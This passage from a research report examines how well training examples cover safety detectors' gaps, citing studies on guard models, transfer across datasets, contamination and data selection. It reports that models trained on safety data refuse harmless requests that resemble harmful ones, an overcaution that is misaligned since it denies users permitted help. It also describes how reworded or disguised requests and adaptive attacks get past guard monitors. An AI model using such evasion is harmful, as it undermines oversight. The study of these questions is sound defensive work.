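The two testing sections don't require developers to test. Their narrow definition covers activities carried out "in the course of, or in connection with" testing whether technology can produce prohibited material, or whether somebody built or adapted it to do so, but doesn't mention keeping the resulting images to train a detector. Unless regulations or a court give "in connection with" a broad meaning, an authorized tester could learn that a model breaks the rule but couldn't keep the violation as a training example.

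## Tests of how much ground violation examples must cover

No set of recorded violations includes every way to break a rule, so a developer needs to estimate how much is missing. Two calculations help if the recorded violations are a random sample.

Suppose disclosures to employers make up 0.5% of a pharmacy's privacy violations. The chance that 600 random violations include none of them is 0.995^600, or about 5%. For a kind of violation that makes up 0.1%, the chance is 55%. If there are 100 kinds as rare as disclosures to employers, the sample will miss about five of them.

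The pharmacy usually won't know which rare kinds of violation exist, but it doesn't need to know this to use the Good–Turing estimate. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines the estimate as the fraction of items in a sample that appear exactly once. If 60 of 1,000 recorded violations are each the only one of their kind, about 6% of the next violations will be of a kind not in the file. This is because if one recorded violation were picked at random and treated as a new arrival, its kind would be new to the other 999 only if it was the sole example, which is true of 60 in 1,000.

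*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for this estimate. With probability at least 1 − γ, it differs from the true share by no more than

1/N + 2.42√(ln(4/γ)/N).

For 1,000 violations and 95% confidence, the margin is 16 percentage points, so the true share could be as high as 22%. Reducing the margin to two points would take about 64,000 violations. This margin covers the worst case, and the usual error is much smaller. But the estimate also depends on how finely someone sorts the violations into kinds, since treating landlords and employers as one kind leaves fewer kinds with a single example.

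Both calculations assume that violations are independent draws from an unchanging distribution, which stops being true once people search for gaps. If the pharmacy's detector recognizes everything except disclosures to employers, it misses 0.5% of ordinary violations. But someone who discovers the gap can use it every time, and the detector will miss every attempt. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) treats the two problems separately and cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who got past twelve recent defenses by adapting their attacks to each one. The auditor in the earlier proof avoided this problem only because every possible violation eventually appeared on its list.

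### What a file can fail to cover

A set of violation examples can cover many topics and still miss violations because of their wording, language or format. Gaps in topic are the easiest to check. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guard models, which detect harmful requests and answers, on categories taken from Instagram's rules. Their average F1 score was 0.715 for hate speech but only 0.273 for identity misrepresentation. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares results for each category with that category's share of the training data. Economic harm made up 3.4% of the training prompts, and three models trained with DPO gave harmful responses to 32.6% of the test prompts about it. For physical harm, the figures were 12.2% and 8.3%. This comparison can't establish that having fewer training prompts caused the higher rate, since a request that enables fraud may be harder to recognize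 than one about violence.

Rewording a request can get it past a detector even when the topic is familiar. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested LlamaGuard on 100 plainly worded harmful requests, and it caught 72%. When they disguised the same requests in three ways that kept the meaning, it caught 50%, 20% and 12%.

Covering more languages can create a new problem. If every Portuguese example in the data is a violation, a learner may treat Portuguese itself as a sign of harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard model for requests, therefore uses both violating and compliant examples in each of 46 languages.

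### Why the closest cases teach the most

Suppose a refill is allowed only after a certain number of days, which the learner doesn't know. If the learner sees a forbidden refill on day 5 and an allowed one on day 90, the limit could fall anywhere in an 85-day range. If the two refills are on days 24 and 26 instead, the range is only two days.

The same is true of rules without a numerical limit. Suppose a request has 20 yes-or-no features and the rule depends on one of them. If a forbidden request and an allowed one differ in only one feature, the rule must depend on that feature, but if they differ in all 20, any of the 20 could explain the labels. Almost any privacy rule would forbid an employee from selling the whole patient database, so a recording of that clear violation provides little information about this rule's boundary.

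Kaushik and colleagues found evidence for this outside safety in 2020 by editing documents just enough to change the correct label. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, classifiers trained on the original documents failed on the edited ones, and vice versa. HaloGuard's developers applied the idea to 2,940 narrow subcategories. For each harmful subcategory, they generated harmless requests with the same topic and alarming vocabulary but a legitimate purpose, such as journalism or defensive security.

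The smaller HaloGuard model, with 0.8 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 90.9 on seven tests, higher than guard models with up to 27 billion. It wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless requests and missed 9.5% of harmful ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the pairs, because HaloGuard also differs from the other models in its categories, languages and base model.

A detector trained only on near-boundary cases can fail on ordinary ones. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes a guard whose only harmless training examples were 450 safe requests containing an alarming word. It scored 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts near 1, the most harmful value. The threshold therefore had to be raised to 0.9995, where the guard caught only 40% of harmful requests, and 18% of those from an outside source. Adding ordinary harmless prompts to the training data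 fixed the problem. Increasing the number of alarming-word requests from 450 to 1,500 did not help further.

### Training on one source and testing on another

Researchers usually test a detector on a random part of its training collection that they set aside beforehand. In *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) also tested on other collections. Their detector, LR-GUARD, weighs a harmless and a harmful reading of each request. They trained three versions, each on a single collection, and tested every version on all three collections, including the two it wasn't trained on. The table gives F1 scores.

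| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |

Comparing scores within a column is more informative than comparing them across a row, because some collections are harder than others. On every collection, the version trained on that collection scored highest, and the others scored about 6 to 15 points lower. Several rival guard models were trained on data from all three collections, so their scores don't show how well they would do on an unfamiliar one.

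Fomin ran a larger test with 18 collections containing 105,000 inputs in total, including harmful requests, attempts to hijack software agents and harmless text. With an ordinary random split, a simple classifier that read the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996. When Fomin left out one collection at a time and tested on it, the AUROC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 points. Some of the drop may come from pooling the scores of classifiers trained on different data, but accuracy on individual collections also fell, by 1 to 25 points.

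The classifiers had partly learned to recognize the collections. Six contained only malicious inputs and five only harmless ones, so recognizing where an input came from was often enough to label it. Fomin measured this by comparing the weight w that the classifier gave each feature with its weight w₍₋ᵢ₎ after leaving out collection i:

r = minᵢ (w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w).

If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 when a set of business emails is left out, the ratio r of the new weight to the old is 0.1, and the feature probably identifies that set rather than harm. Depending on the model, 28% to 44% of the most important features were such shortcuts. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight, didn't close the gap.

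Transfer was even worse for detectors that judge an image together with a request. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.48 to 0.67 for classifiers trained on one benchmark and tested on another, compared with 0.80 to 0.98 for classifiers trained on the target benchmark. With thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate, the transferred classifiers caught at most 14.4% of the harmful cases. Even the ideal threshold raised the best result only to 14.8%, because the classifiers did not reliably rank harmful cases above harmless ones.

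### Leaving out whole categories of harm

A developer worried about unforeseen harms needs a stricter test, in which the detector is trained on some categories of harm and tested on another. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) applied this test to 14 categories, leaving out one at a time. The researchers fitted a classifier to the internal activity of a Llama model and used a rotation to transfer it to a model with a different design. The classifier had an AUROC of 1.00 on the categories it hadn't seen, compared with 0.51 for a control that scrambled the correspondence between the two models.

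This is good evidence that different harms can share a signal inside a language model, but it probably overstates how well a detector would handle a new harm in practice. Leaving out a category within one collection keeps the labeling rules and the style of the requests the same, whereas both changed in Fomin's test. A perfect score also suggests that the harmful and harmless prompts were easy to tell apart.

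*StepShield* (2026) tested detectors of rogue behavior by software agents in a similar way. A language model acting as judge lost an average of 0.02 on a score for intervening early when its instructions contained no examples from the category under test. A detector made of fixed text patterns lost 0.07 on average, and 0.14 on tampering with the software supply chain. A capable judge may therefore not need an example of each category in its instructions. But *StepShield* didn't retrain the judge, which could have learned about every category during pretraining, so the result doesn't show that a judge could do without ever having seen an example.

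### When the test shares a source with the training data

The version trained on WildGuardMix caught 96.7% of the disguised harmful requests in WildJailbreak, which Islam and colleagues describe as out of domain for that version. But six of the eight creators of WildGuardMix also worked on WildJailbreak, so the two datasets may be similar, which would make the test less independent than it looks.

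Copied items are easier to find. The developers of the guard model *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) removed training items that overlapped with benchmarks, then checked again after training. They still found overlap for 21.3% of the Aegis 2.0 test prompts, including 176 word-for-word copies. A detector that is right on 80% of new prompts and has memorized the answers to 21.3% of the test would score about 84%.

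The same check found 27.1% overlap for a Russian test and 0.07% for an English one, although the English test was a translation of the same original items. Comparing strings of words can't detect a translated copy, or what *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) calls derivative contamination, in which the test questions are new but the documents they are based on are in the training data. A pharmacy that wrote a private test from published privacy rulings would have this problem even if it never showed the test to anyone.

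Writing new prompts avoids copying but makes scores harder to compare. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports a 57.2% drop in performance on prompts that didn't come from public benchmarks, and suggests contamination as a possible cause. The new prompts may also have been harder. *Shieldstral* (2026) instead changes the names and boundaries of the harm categories between training and testing. For each category, it then generates one example from that category and one from a closely related category, so that a detector can't score well by recognizing harm in general.

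### From chat messages to agents

The *UNIGUARD* experiments described earlier changed the format but kept the kinds of harm largely familiar. Before its extra training, the detector did very badly on agent logs and stated policies, though it had F1 scores between about 66 and 86 on chat tests. Detectors built for one format also failed on others. The one that did best on the policy test scored only 7.1 on the agent logs.

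Pham and colleagues removed one format at a time from the training data to find out which ones mattered. Removing requests, answers or conversations lowered no score by more than 0.4 points. Removing logs of a single agent lowered the two agent scores by about 4 points each, and removing logs of several agents lowered them by 3.3 and 1.6. The single-agent logs made up 47% of the data, so quantity may explain part of the difference.

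Even without them, the detector scored 62.4 on the agent test, far above the original 9.8, presumably because it could still learn from the logs of several agents. Nobody tested transfer in the other direction, because none of the benchmarks evaluated several agents working together.

Adding examples with written policies raised the policy score from 64.8 to 70.3, but the other two scores rose by less than half a point. Increasing the detector's size from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters added about one point at most. In these experiments, data in the right format mattered much more than detector size. Pham and colleagues make no claim about entirely new kinds of harm.

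Another experiment tested whether the detector's confidence training helped it decide when to ask for a review. The detector used a confidence threshold that let it decide at least 80% of familiar cases, and it passed the rest to a reviewer. On the new formats, it decided 73% to 78% of cases, compared with only 34% to 42% without the confidence training.

### Learning unfamiliar inputs after release

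A detector that recognizes unfamiliar inputs can also ask for new training data. *AdaptiveGuard* trains a small language model on safe and unsafe requests and records the average position of each group in its internal activity. For a new input, it measures the Mahalanobis distance to both averages and takes the smaller,

d(x) = min(d_safe(x), d_unsafe(x)).

The system treats an input as unfamiliar if this distance is greater than it is for 99% of the training requests. A one-class detector would measure only the distance from safe text, so it would also flag familiar kinds of harm.

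Yang and colleagues tested the system on 1,050 harmful requests in ten kinds of disguise and 954 ordinary requests. It recognized about 95% of the disguised requests as unfamiliar, and 96.8% of its flags were correct. The test may have been easier than these results suggest, because all the training requests were under 100 characters, while some disguises add a lot of text. The researchers also used 17,176 disguised requests from a public collection to teach the system what unfamiliar inputs look like, so some of the ten disguises may not have been new to the system.

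The system then learned from the flagged requests one at a time. It reached its best detection rate for a disguise after a median of two updates, compared with four for LlamaGuard, although the slowest took 38. Its F1 on ordinary requests stayed around 85%. In another test, one copy of the system learned all ten disguises in sequence and caught 100% of each. But Yang and colleagues measured detection of each disguise just after the system learned it, so the test doesn't show whether it could still catch the earlier ones.

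A larger problem is that every unfamiliar input in the experiment was harmful, so the experiment didn't test benign shift, in which inputs are unfamiliar but harmless. If a pharmacy's first unfamiliar inputs were questions in Portuguese, a system that learned to treat them as violations would get worse with every update. To prevent this, somebody would have to label the flagged inputs before the system learned from them, and some of the labeled examples would have to be harmless requests in the new format.

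### Choosing examples instead of adding more

Labeling costs money, so developers want to know which examples are worth adding. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on 20,000 general instructions plus a few safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues' collection. In a preliminary test with 50 examples of each type, refusals of harmful requests worked better than safe answers or refusals of harmless requests. The researchers then compared random examples with examples spread evenly over categories of harm. The table gives harmfulness on a scale from 0 to 4, where the model scored 2.37 without any safety examples.

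| Safety examples added | Random | Spread over categories | Refusals only, spread over categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The paper reports reducing harmfulness by up to 41% with 0.05% additional data. This result comes from another selection method, which chose the refusals most similar to known examples of each harm. With 100 of these refusals, the harmfulness score was 1.39. But adding 100 examples to 20,000 is an increase of 0.5%, ten times the stated figure. Adding 100 random safety examples lowered the score to 1.84, so most of the reduction came from adding any safety examples at all.

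Selecting examples clearly helped when there were few of them, but it was no substitute for having more. The best 100 examples did only slightly better than 150 random ones, and much worse than 250. Spreading examples over categories made almost no difference with 100 examples and a modest difference with 150. Larger sets also made the models refuse more harmless requests, which is the best reason to prefer a small, well-chosen set.

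In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for small sets, using models that reason before they answer. They gathered about 530,000 harmful requests from 18 sources and removed duplicates, which left 40,961. Another model wrote a reasoned response to each, based on a written policy. GPT-4o graded the responses, and only 2,368 got full marks on all three criteria. The researchers then repeatedly removed examples from the most common sources and categories until 1,000 remained.

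The table shows the share of safe responses on four tests, averaged over two models. SafeChain is an earlier collection of safety examples with reasoning.

| Training data | Safe responses |
|---|---|
| No safety examples | 40.6% |
| SafeChain, 1,000 random examples | 66.6% |
| SafeChain, 40,000 examples | 71.0% |
| 1,000 lower-graded examples from the STAR-1 pool | 80.0% |
| STAR-1 without the reasoning | 66.7% |
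| STAR-1 | 91.8% |

Using forty times as much SafeChain data added only about 4 points, while better responses added far more. Wang and colleagues name diversity as one of their three design principles, but these comparisons test the other two, reasoning and filtering. They did not test what would happen if the 1,000 requests covered fewer categories. Removing the reasoning from the responses lowered safety by 25 points, even though the requests covered the same range. The benefit of reasoning also depended on the model. Ordinary language models, which answer without reasoning first, improved by 10.7 points when the training responses included reasoning and by 14.3 points when they did not.

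STAR-1 also made the models too cautious. Two models answered an average of 68.9% of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o write harmless variants of the training requests and added the 915 that passed a check to the training data. The average rose to 78.1%, but the models' safety rate fell from 94.0% to 90.3%.
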